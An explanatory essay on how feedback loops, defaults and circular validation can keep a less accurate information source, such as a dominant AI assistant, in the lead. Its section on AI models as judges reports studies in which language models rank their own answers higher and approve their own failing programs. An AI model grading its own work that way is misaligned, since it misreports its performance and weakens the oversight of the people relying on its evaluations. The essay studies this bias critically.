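A difference in accuracy changes the outcome of the original urn, though perhaps very slowly. In a made-up example, the urn starts with 900 balls for an incumbent that is right 75% of the time and 100 for a newcomer that is right 85% of the time. Each user draws a ball, consults that source, and adds a ball of the same colour only if the answer was right. Sariev, Fortini and Petrone (2021) prove in *Infinite-color randomly reinforced urns with dominant colors* that, for a broad class of urns, the share of the options with the highest expected reinforcement approaches 100%, as the newcomer's would here.

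But when the incumbent's count has grown by a factor of m, the newcomer's has typically grown by m^(0.85/0.75), which is only slightly more. The newcomer needs to make up a ninefold gap, so it draws level when

m^(0.10/0.75) = 9

This gives an m of about 14 million, by which time the urn holds about 26 billion balls. If the incumbent were right only half as often as the newcomer, the two would draw level at about 16,000 balls. The more accurate source therefore always gets ahead eventually in this urn, but if it is only modestly better, that can take longer than any real market lasts.

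A few people who ignore popularity can help a more accurate newcomer catch up much faster. Suppose 10% of new users test both sources and choose the more accurate one, while the rest copy a randomly chosen earlier user. If the newcomer starts with 100 of the first 1,000 users, it draws level when the total reaches about 357,000.

If the copiers respond to the square of popularity, however, the same 10% of independent users are too few for the newcomer to win. Its share rises from 10% to about 11.5% and stays there, because it attracts the independent users and almost nobody else. The newcomer would win only if more than about 17% of users chose independently. Whether the more accurate source prevails thus depends on how strongly people respond to popularity, how many judge for themselves, and how much the sources differ in accuracy.

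### Increasing returns

The economist Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them, a property he called increasing returns. In his 1989 model, people from two groups with different favourite technologies arrive in random order. They choose their favourite at first, but once one technology is far enough ahead, its larger user base outweighs the other group's preference, and everyone chooses it from then on.

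Suppose half of the people arriving prefer the more accurate of two sources and half prefer the other, perhaps because it is easier to use. Those who prefer the easier source give it up once the accurate one leads by five users, while those who prefer the accurate source give it up only once the easier one leads by 15. Until either happens, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead by one in either direction. The accurate source has a 15/20, or 75%, chance of reaching its five-user lead first. In the other 25% of cases, everyone ends up choosing the less accurate source.

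In this example, people can judge both sources correctly and still choose the less accurate one because it has become more useful to them in other ways. How often this has happened in real markets is disputed. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived despite a better alternative, but the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that there was only weak evidence that the alternative was better.

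### Testing whether success breeds success

Real markets run only once, so nobody can see which other products might have succeeded. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, solved this problem by running the same market several times. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world.

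The researchers ran two versions of this experiment. In the first, the songs appeared in random positions on a grid, and in the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. In both, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment, where popularity was more conspicuous.

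Quality still limited the effect of early popularity. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. On average, better songs did better in the eight worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could have almost any result. The best songs also had the most variable market shares, so even a song that was likely to succeed could do so by very different amounts.

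The researchers manipulated only popularity, and they suspect that its effect is stronger in real markets, which have advertising, reviews and friends who share opinions. But the quality they measured is a matter of taste, and everyone who listened to a song could judge it at once. A user who never learns the right answer can't judge a source of facts this way, so quality might limit popularity less.

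*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later study by Salganik and Watts, tested the effect of false popularity. They inverted the download counts in a similar market with 12,207 participants, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall.

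In 2014, Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues reported field experiments in which they gave early successes at random to people on four websites. They donated to Kickstarter projects, marked Epinions reviews as helpful, gave awards to Wikipedia editors and signed Change.org petitions. On each site, the recipients later did better than similar people who had received nothing. But larger gifts brought little additional success, which suggests that the feedback weakens.

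In a 2013 experiment, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news website a false initial upvote or downvote. Comments with a false upvote finished with higher ratings, while later readers corrected the false downvotes. Those readers could still see the downvoted comments, whereas a person who has stopped consulting a source no longer sees its content.

### Learning from users

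Popularity can also improve a source. A company that sees which answers users accept, correct or abandon can use this to improve its answers. The most popular source may then be the most accurate, even if a rival would have become more accurate with the same number of users.

The value of more data usually falls as data accumulate. Suppose that after a company has collected 10,000 ratings, 10% of its answers contain errors that more data could remove, and that this error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings. An incumbent with 90,000 ratings would have a rate of 3.3%, which is 6.7 percentage points lower than that of a rival with 10,000. If the companies had nine million and one million ratings, the same ninefold lead would reduce errors by only 0.7 points. A rival with a better design could overcome that smaller gap, but it might never collect its first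 million ratings.

*Competing Bandits* (2017) began a line of research on this problem, in which companies compete for users and each learns from the users it attracts. Each company faces its own bandit problem, because trying less familiar answers may improve its service later but makes it worse now, and the company loses the feedback of users who leave. *Competing Bandits* (2020) shows that intense competition can therefore push companies towards always giving the answer that currently looks best, even though this leaves users worse off in the long run.

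*The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) simulates users choosing between two companies by reputation, the average quality of each company's recent service. The incumbent begins with data to learn from and a more established reputation, and either one alone gave it a significant advantage. A rival with a poor early reputation attracts few users, learns little from them, and so struggles to improve its reputation. The data gave the incumbent a larger advantage than the reputation did when it used a more advanced method of exploring. An incumbent with a temporary monopoly also had more reason to adopt such a method, because it could experiment without losing users to a competitor.

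The simulations show how an early lead could last, but not how much an AI company gains from each additional user. An assistant can also become more useful to one person by learning about her. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives this as one reason switching providers is hard, since people can't easily take their chat history, or the personalisation built on it, with them. That history might keep a user with an assistant even if it never made the assistant's facts more reliable.

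### How concentrated the use of assistants is

ChatGPT leads on all three measures in the table below, but by very different margins. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) reports the analytics firm Similarweb's estimates of web visits to seven assistants. Graphite's count, reported in *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), adds mobile app sessions and covers six assistants. Pew Research Center asked US adults which chatbots they ever use.

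| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide web visits, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Worldwide web and app sessions, July–September 2026 | 81.4% | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| US adults who ever use it, February 2026 | 44% | 24% | 6% |

Session counts give the most weight to people who open an app many times a day, while Pew's figures count occasional and constant users equally. Mobile devices accounted for 89% of Graphite's sessions, according to Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, so web visits alone miss much of people's use. Graphite's count leaves out desktop apps, and the company sells marketing services related to AI search.

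The original urn offers a rough test of whether ChatGPT's popularity is reinforcing itself. If new use went to each assistant in proportion to its existing share, the shares would stay about the same. According to Similarweb, total web visits to assistants rose from 8.43 billion in October 2025 to 10.68 billion a year later, while ChatGPT's visits fell by 2%, so all of the net growth went to its rivals. In Graphite's broader count, ChatGPT's sessions rose by 24% in the year to September, and it received 58.9% of all added sessions. These figures imply that it began the year with about 90% of sessions, so its share of the growth was well below its share of the market.

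By either count, ChatGPT's lead has recently grown more slowly than proportional feedback would predict. The comparison is only approximate, because use in a given month is not a running total like the balls in an urn. ChatGPT's share of web visits has also declined unevenly. It fell from 76.5% in February 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026, then recovered to 57.4% in September before slipping again. Gemini's share has fallen every month since peaking at 28.6% in June.

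The AI assistant market can remain concentrated while its leader loses share. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026). Most of the web share ChatGPT has lost has gone to assistants from two other large companies, while Perplexity, a smaller rival, lost 60% of its web visits in a year.

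### Using several assistants and switching between them

Many people who use chatbots have tried more than one. Pew's figures for seven chatbots add up to 116% of US adults, but *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about half of adults use chatbots at all, so users must average more than two each. Apptopia's finding that one user in five has several apps suggests a lower average, probably because Pew asked about any use.

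People who try several assistants may not consult them all regularly. Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* reports that members of a paid survey panel had used an average of 4.2 chatbots, but the typical member used only one every day. Inflection AI is an AI company, and people who join online panels may be unusually keen on technology. If the pattern is general, many users have tried a rival but don't keep their opinion of it up to date.

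Switching is much easier for software developers who use OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps there commonly use several models at once, and that new models gain users quickly before levelling off within weeks. Some mainly attract new users, while others take them from competitors. Between May and September 2025, closed models, which only their developers control, handled about 80% of the text on OpenRouter, although open models were much cheaper and performed about 90% as well. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US companies handled only 23%. The two figures don't cover exactly the same models, but the change is large enough to show that an early lead can disappear quickly where switching is easy.

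Among businesses, the leading supplier changed even though few customers switched. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Yet only 11% of business teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Companies mostly added suppliers instead of replacing them. A newcomer can therefore overtake an incumbent in a growing market by winning new spending, even if few of the incumbent's customers leave.

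These changes show that early popularity hasn't secured a permanent lead, but publicity may explain some of them. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) links Claude's growth in early 2026 to its Super Bowl advertisements and Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, before ChatGPT regained the lead. Claude's web visits rose by another 24% in October, shortly after Anthropic released three new models. Better answers may have attracted some of those users, but visit counts don't distinguish them from people responding to publicity.

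### Defaults and built-in assistants

An established company can give a new assistant an audience before the assistant has a reputation. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* describes how Google has built Gemini into Search, Gmail, Chrome and Android, and how Microsoft has built Copilot into Windows and its office software. Late in 2025, about twice as many US Android users reached Gemini through the operating system as through its separate app, according to Sensor Tower figures in Business Ghana's *ChatGPT’s user growth has slowed*.

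Such placement works against ChatGPT's lead but may strengthen Google's position as a provider of information. If people keep using Gemini because it is already on their phones, a more accurate independent assistant has to overcome the same inertia that kept some participants in the Bing experiment on their default search engine.

Distribution doesn't guarantee use, however. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* notes that Apple has not turned the iPhone's reach into much conversational use of its assistant, Siri. The same article predicts that mobile use of Gemini will grow as Google replaces Google Assistant with it, without users having to change their habits. That growth would be weak evidence of what users think of Gemini's accuracy.

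### Whether assistants favour prominent websites

An assistant could also affect the popularity of the sources it cites. If it often cites well-known websites, its users will visit those sites more, and other writers may then link to them. In a 2025 study of AI search systems from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, Kai-Cheng Yang found that a small number of news outlets received a large share of the news citations. The systems may cite these outlets often because the outlets are popular, or because they publish more, cover more subjects or are more reliable. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare how often assistants cite well-known and obscure sites that answer the same question equally well.

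For now, the direct effect on most websites' traffic is probably small. Graphite's data suggest that assistants supply less than 1% of the average site's visits, and in the United States ordinary search results sent 49 times as many visitors as assistants did in the second quarter of 2026. But worldwide visits from assistants grew by 92% in the year to July, and 60% of them came from ChatGPT. Traffic also understates the assistants' influence, because people who read an answer without opening its links still learn what the cited sites reported.

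## When a trusted source shapes the records used to check it

A user who doubts an assistant's answer may check it against a website, a journal article or her organisation's files. This verifies the answer only if the people who wrote those records didn't get the claim from the assistant. Circular validation means checking a source against records that the source has shaped. It especially favours dominant sources, because the more people rely on a source, the more of its answers they write down.

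### How a fair test can favour the worse source

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incumbent is right on 80% of two-answer questions and a rival on 90%, and that their errors are independent. A tester compares both with a set of reference records. Half of the records come from independent investigation and are always right. People copied the other half from the incumbent, but the tester doesn't know this. The incumbent matches every copied record and 80% of the others:

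0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90

The rival matches 90% of the independent records. It matches a copied record when both sources are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Its score is therefore

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.82

The tester treats both sources alike and still picks the worse one. Testing them on more records of the same kind would only make her more confident in the wrong ranking.

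If the copied share is c, the incumbent scores 0.8 + 0.2c and the rival scores 0.9 − 0.16c, so the incumbent leads by 0.36c − 0.10.

| Share of records copied from the incumbent | Incumbent's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 90% |
| 25% | 85% | 86% |
| 50% | 90% | 82% |
| 75% | 95% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% | 74% |

The incumbent moves ahead once about 28% of the records are copies. A perfect rival would match all the independent records but only 80% of the copied ones, so it would tie with the incumbent when half the records are copies and lose when more are. Beyond that point, if people choose sources by such tests, even a perfect rival could not displace the incumbent. The incumbent's success may also lead people to copy more of its answers.

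The half-copied records are 90% correct, so a spot check would find little wrong with them, but every error in them is also an error by the incumbent. If the same number of errors fell at random, the incumbent would score 74% and the rival 82%, and the tester would correctly choose the rival. Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* showed a similar effect for medical tests. An imperfect reference strongly distorted the estimated difference between two tests only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's errors and the other's were not.

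### When a test helps to decide the right answer

Medical researchers use the term "incorporation bias" for a form of circular validation in which the result of the test under study is part of the standard used to judge it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, this bias makes a test look better both at detecting disease and at ruling it out, and it often occurs when the standard is a doctor's judgment.

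For example, a study might test whether a hand X-ray can predict which broken fingers will need surgery, and count a prediction as right if the surgeon operates. But the surgeon looks at the X-ray before deciding, so if she operated unnecessarily because of the X-ray, the prediction would still count as right. The example comes from *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, which finds the same flaw in three studies of how well police officers recognise drug impairment. In each study, the field sobriety test was part of both the method being tested and the standard for deciding who was impaired.

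A test can influence the standard it is checked against without being part of that standard. A doctor who knows that an ultrasound found a blood clot may search the follow-up scan used to check it more carefully, and so be more likely to find a clot.

A reference standard can also depend on the same evidence as the system it is used to test. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* discusses AI systems that detect inflammation around the root of a tooth. Researchers often score such a system against labels that experts assign from the same X-ray. If the inflammation doesn't show on the image, the system and the experts both miss it, and the system's answer counts as correct. A separate three-dimensional scan would be independent of the X-ray but still imperfect, since it detects only 89% to 91% of the cases that tissue samples confirm. Its errors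 would usually lower every system's score, but they would be less likely to favour one system over another.

### When a prediction decides where people look

Some records are accurate but incomplete because people look for evidence mainly where a source tells them to. In medicine, patients who test positive are more likely to get a thorough follow-up than those who test negative. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that if researchers leave out patients who weren't followed up, they overestimate the test's ability to detect disease. Suppose a test catches 60 of 100 ill people, and doctors follow up all 60 but only four of the 40 it missed. The records then show 60 detections in 64 cases, or 94%, when the true rate is 60%.

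*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can become self-reinforcing. The paper models software that uses past crime records to decide where police should patrol. Each day one officer visits one of two areas, chosen with a probability equal to its share of recorded crime. Any crime she discovers there goes into the records. The model works like the earlier urn in which only right answers added a ball.

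If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, all the patrols eventually go to the second area, although it should get only about 52% of them. The records then seem to confirm the software's forecast that nearly all crime happens there. Judged by those records, a correct rival forecast of almost equal crime in the two areas would look badly wrong.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. The higher-crime of two areas should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the simulation moved towards sending it all of them. Residents' reports help because they reach the police from both areas. If these reports counted as much as officers' discoveries, the researchers' formula implies that the higher-crime area would receive about 60% of patrols. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate wherever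 the police go, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is generous. These simulations show how records can mislead, but they don't measure how far any police force was misled.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

A prediction can also make itself true. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. It builds a model to predict who will live for at least six months, and treats only patients with good prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people who would benefit most.

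A hypothetical example shows why the model still looks good. Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive for six months. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with radiotherapy and 30% without it. Once the hospital stops giving the second group radiotherapy, the survival gap between the groups doubles from 20 to 40 percentage points. The model is now better at telling survivors from non-survivors. The chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half, rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

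Here the records are true, since the patients did die, but the model helped cause the deaths that seem to confirm it. Comparing the predicted percentages with the results would reveal a problem, because the model predicted that half of the patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 30% did. But passing this check doesn't show that a model is useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's percentages are right both before and after doctors start using it, it has changed nothing and is useless for their decisions.

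Conversely, an accurate warning can look false if doctors act on it and save the patient. In the researchers' simplified setting, when a hospital that treated nobody starts treating high-risk patients, a decline in the model's apparent performance is a sign that it helped. Someone who trusts sources according to whether their predictions come true could therefore abandon the most useful one.

### Claims that return as citations

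In July 2008, an American student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. British newspapers and a book from a university press later used the name, and Wikipedia's editors eventually cited a newspaper article as evidence for it. The cartoonist Randall Munroe called this process citogenesis. Once the false detail is in Wikipedia, the process can continue without anyone lying. A journalist repeats the detail without naming Wikipedia as the source, and an editor looking for a reference finds the journalist's article.

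When newspapers repeat a claim from Wikipedia, a reader who takes them for independent confirmation will be far too confident in the claim, just like a user who compares assistants that share errors. She may also come to trust both Wikipedia and the newspapers more because they agree.

### How much of the written record comes from AI

The share of web pages containing AI-generated text rose from close to zero before 2022 to nearly 25% by August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). The study ran several AI-text detectors on a sample of more than five million pages and corrected for the detectors' error rates. The share was much lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones, and the pages most central in the web's network of links had become the least likely to contain such text. If people mostly use well-known pages to check claims, the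 records they rely on may contain less AI-generated text than the web as a whole.

Figures for reference works and research papers are older. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an analysis using the detector GPTZero, suggesting that AI may have generated more than 5% of new English Wikipedia articles. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites estimates that authors used AI to modify 17.5% of computer science preprints in 2024, and at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts in PubMed, a biomedical database. In medicine, *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* describes software that listens to consultations and writes the notes. At one large group of practices, the software produced more than 2.5 million notes within a year.

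These studies measure how much text came from AI, not how much of it is wrong. An author who uses an assistant to tidy her English may take no claims from it. The figures show that an assistant's errors can enter the records in many ways, but not that anyone has misjudged an assistant's accuracy as a result.

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how AI-written records affect later AI systems by having language models summarise hospital stays from patients' records. The summaries were modestly but consistently worse when the records contained earlier AI-written summaries than when they contained the same amount of copied or template text. This is evidence that AI-written text in records can do harm, but the experiment didn't test whether it makes an AI system look more accurate than it is.

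### Invented references that pass as real

Invented references are easier to trace than other errors because a paper either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched bibliographic databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references had always failed to match, for instance because of formatting errors, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references since language models came into wide use. From data up to August, they estimated that the four collections they studied would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. In biology preprints later published in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version.

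Google Scholar, a search engine that researchers use to check references, now has entries for some papers that don't exist. It lists them only because other papers cite the invented titles, so someone who looks up a doubtful reference may find what seems to be confirmation. Zhao and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. It accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented reference with that many citations would have passed. This is one reason their total may be too low.

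*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the study by Zhao and colleagues with an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, which found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 by early 2026. Zhao's team estimated a much higher number, 8,140 invented references in one month for the same biomedical archive. Part of the difference may be that Topaz's team classified individual references, while Zhao's estimated an overall increase without deciding which ones were invented.

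Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged for invented references remained uncorrected. He said in HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* that other papers were already citing some of the invented references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three conferences in their own field, language technology, in 2024 and 2025.

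Invented references also tend to favour scientists who are already prominent. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the real scientists they named had on average 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. All these audits demonstrate contamination, but nobody has yet measured how often a contaminated database leads readers to accept a false claim or to overrate the assistant that made it.

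### AI models as judges of accuracy

Developers often have one language model grade other models' answers, because human experts are slow and expensive. People then use those grades as the record for comparing the models' accuracy. If the grader also grades its own answers, it shapes the record used to check it, much like the incumbent in the worked example.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for one of the Qwen models to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

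This bias can change which model wins. The published figures imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers first, with an average rank of 1.4, while the other models ranked them at 3.7. The eight judges together put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first. A hospital that relied on Terra as its only judge would therefore have picked Terra. The physicians' review of the answers is unfinished, so it isn't yet clear whether that would have been a mistake. So far, the study shows that models rank their own answers higher than other models do, but it hasn't shown that they misjudge accuracy.

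*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) shows that models can misjudge their own work. The researchers had 12 models write computer programs and judge whether each program would pass a series of tests, then compared the verdicts with the actual results. Eight of the models were significantly more likely to approve a failing program if they had written it. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to approve a failing program of its own as one written by an unrelated model, even though 97% of its verdicts were right. The bias was much weaker for simple instructions such as avoiding commas, where it was statistically significant for only two models. A majority vote of five judges reduced the bias on those instructions but didn't remove it.

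A model may approve its own mistakes simply because it can't recognise them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing how often judges preferred their own wrong answer with how often they preferred another model's wrong answer to the same question. With this comparison, about half of the earlier findings of self-preference were no longer statistically significant. In a reading test, for example, Llama 4 Scout preferred its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it preferred other models' wrong answers.

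Writing style may explain some of the remaining self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story requirements chosen from a shared list, so the sets carried no trace of writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the sets were unlabelled, but judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own, even when the label was false. By contrast, Ansari and colleagues found that showing the authors' real names with full answers slightly reduced the bias.

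Barring models from grading themselves isn't enough to prevent biased grading. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared nine judges and 39 models and found that every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges also favour models trained on their output. A rival that makes different mistakes from the judge is therefore at a disadvantage, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.

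A dominant company could gain from biased judging. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models are the most popular judges in tests of medical AI. In their own study, the two OpenAI models had the largest ranking bias. But no study has shown that biased judging led a hospital, or anyone else, to choose a less accurate system.

### What breaks the circle

Records from before a source had any influence can't contain errors copied from it. A search for "Brazilian aardvark" finds no use of the name before the student's edit, which suggests that all later mentions come from that edit. But old records can't settle questions about recent events, and an AI model may have learned their contents in training, which would make it look more accurate than it is on new questions. Pombal and colleagues used only programming problems from after 4 January 2025 to reduce this risk. The most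 useful old records for testing an assistant are those its developers never had, such as unpublished archives.

Provenance, a record's origin, allows a tester to leave out the copies. She doesn't have to find them all. In the worked example with half of the records copied, removing about 62% of the copies would put the rival back in front. *Clinical Model Autophagy*, a theoretical paper, argues for provenance controls to keep AI-written medical records out of the data that later systems learn from. AI-text detectors are a poor substitute because they can't identify an assistant's claim once a person has rewritten it in her own words.

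When a source decides where people look, a tester can correct the records if she knows how often it sent them to each place. Suppose police spend 90% of their patrols in one area and 10% in another, and crime is equally common in both. They will discover nine crimes in the first area for every one in the second. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding 90% of the discoveries from the first area and 10% from the second, which leaves 0.9 from each. In their simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct split. The method needs at least occasional patrols in both areas, because it has no discoveries to correct in an area police never visit.

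The best protection is to check the source against outcomes it can't affect. A program's test results don't depend on a model's assessment of it, and rain doesn't depend on the forecast. When a model's predictions do affect patients' outcomes, a hospital can compare survival with and without the model's advice, ideally by assigning patients at random. In the radiotherapy illustration, overall survival fell from 60% to 50% while the model's apparent performance improved.

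A few independent records can be more useful than a large archive partly copied from one of the sources being tested. With just 100 independent records, the tester in the worked example would rank the two sources correctly about 97% of the time. With 10,000 records, half of them copied from the incumbent, she would almost certainly get the ranking wrong.

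## When an AI assistant learns from people who learn from it

The records that people use to check an assistant can also help to train its next version. Developers train assistants on text people have written and on users' ratings of answers, and both may reflect what earlier versions told those people. Users can repeat an assistant's mistake in their own writing, where it can look to developers like evidence that the assistant was right. Researchers have recently built several mathematical models of this loop, but most take people's reliance on the assistant as given, which limits what they can show about whether a better source would replace the assistant.

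### How a shared belief can lock in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people and one AI system, all estimating the same unknown number. Everyone gets a new noisy measurement in each round. People tell the AI their current estimates and how precise they think these are, and the AI combines the reports and sends everyone the result.

Two numbers describe trust in this model. The AI multiplies the precision each person claims by λ₁, and each person multiplies the precision the AI claims by λ₂. A value of 0 means ignoring the other party, 1 means accepting its claimed precision in full, and anything above 1 means trusting it more than oneself.

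People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own reports. The AI makes the same mistake about them, so each measurement goes round the loop again and again. Every trip multiplies its weight by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

where N counts the AI as well as the people. If this factor is at most 1, everyone eventually learns the truth. If it is above 1, they are certain to settle on a wrong value and become ever more confident in it. In this model it is a belief that locks in, regardless of which source people use.

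With 1,000 people and one AI, the product of λ₁ and λ₂ has to exceed only 0.001, which it does if both are above about 0.032. If the factor is 0.9, the repetitions of a measurement fade, and in total they give it ten times its original weight. Every measurement gains equally, so new evidence still moves people towards the truth. If the factor is 1.1, a measurement counts 1.1 times as much as one that arrived a trip later. Measurements from the first trip then keep about 9% of the total weight however many follow, so their errors never average out.

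Whether the threshold is as easy to cross as it looks depends on how trust changes with the size of the group. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. If the AI gave all 1,000 people together the weight of one person, λ₁ would be 0.001, and beliefs would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. That condition would be the same for a million people. A large population therefore raises the risk of lock-in only if training adds up people's confidence instead of averaging it.

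In this model, a wrong belief can still be very close to the truth. With 1,000 people, equal trust in both directions and a factor of 1.1, the final estimate would be about as accurate as the average of 20,000 independent measurements, so its typical error would be less than 1% of a single measurement's. The loop would do more harm if early evidence misled everyone in the same way, because later evidence that could correct them would get little weight.

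Qiu and colleagues extend their result to trust that varies over time and between people. But in the main model, people don't change their trust in the AI after finding out whether it was right, and they have no rival AI to turn to. An inaccurate assistant would keep its users because the model includes no way for them to leave.

### Evidence from simulations and real conversations

To test whether opinions would converge when expressed in ordinary language, the researchers had 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum Change My View. Another copy played an expert, who sent the group a summary of its opinions. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic across eight runs, including one in which the average opinion began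 near the middle.

The simulated people received no outside evidence, and the researchers told them how far to trust the expert. They were also copies of one model, so they may have converged on opinions it already tended to produce. Because the topics were matters of opinion, the simulation can't show that anyone came to believe something false.

Qiu and colleagues then analysed 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, recorded over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. By their main measure, variety fell over time in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 ones. They also examined three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, and the trend in variety turned downwards at all three. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after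 updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

These findings are weak evidence for the loop. Users may have raised a narrower range of ideas without believing anything false, and the study didn't measure their trust in the assistant. It also isn't clear that the new versions had learned from these users. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why variety dropped.

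### How quickly an assistant should learn from its users

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI system to the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly average their own opinions with those of others. Each person starts with one independent piece of evidence and never gets any more. The AI's answer changes in each round according to

new answer = ρ × old answer + (1 − ρ) × average of people's beliefs

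The average can give some people more weight than others, just as training data give more weight to groups that write more. A low ρ means that the AI updates quickly. Each person puts a fixed weight on the AI's answer and the rest on the people she listens to. Everyone eventually agrees. The learning gap is the distance between their shared belief and the simple average of the original evidence.

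Acemoglu and colleagues consider a majority and a minority whose members talk mostly within their own group. Without the AI, the majority's evidence has more influence than the group's share of the population justifies. A developer could correct this by choosing the right training weights, but she doesn't know exactly how segregated the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. The researchers prove that if the AI updates more slowly than a certain threshold, some choices of weights reduce the learning gap in every case she has to allow for, but practically none do if it updates faster.

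This example uses invented numbers. The majority is twice as large as the minority, people are five times as likely to be connected to a member of their own group as of the other, and the AI gives everyone equal weight in training. The majority's evidence should then determine 67% of the final belief, but without the AI it determines 76%. The table shows its share with the AI.

| Weight people put on the AI | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.99) |
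|---|---|---|
| 20% in both groups | 72% | 67% |
| 5% in the majority, 80% in the minority | 79% | 68% |

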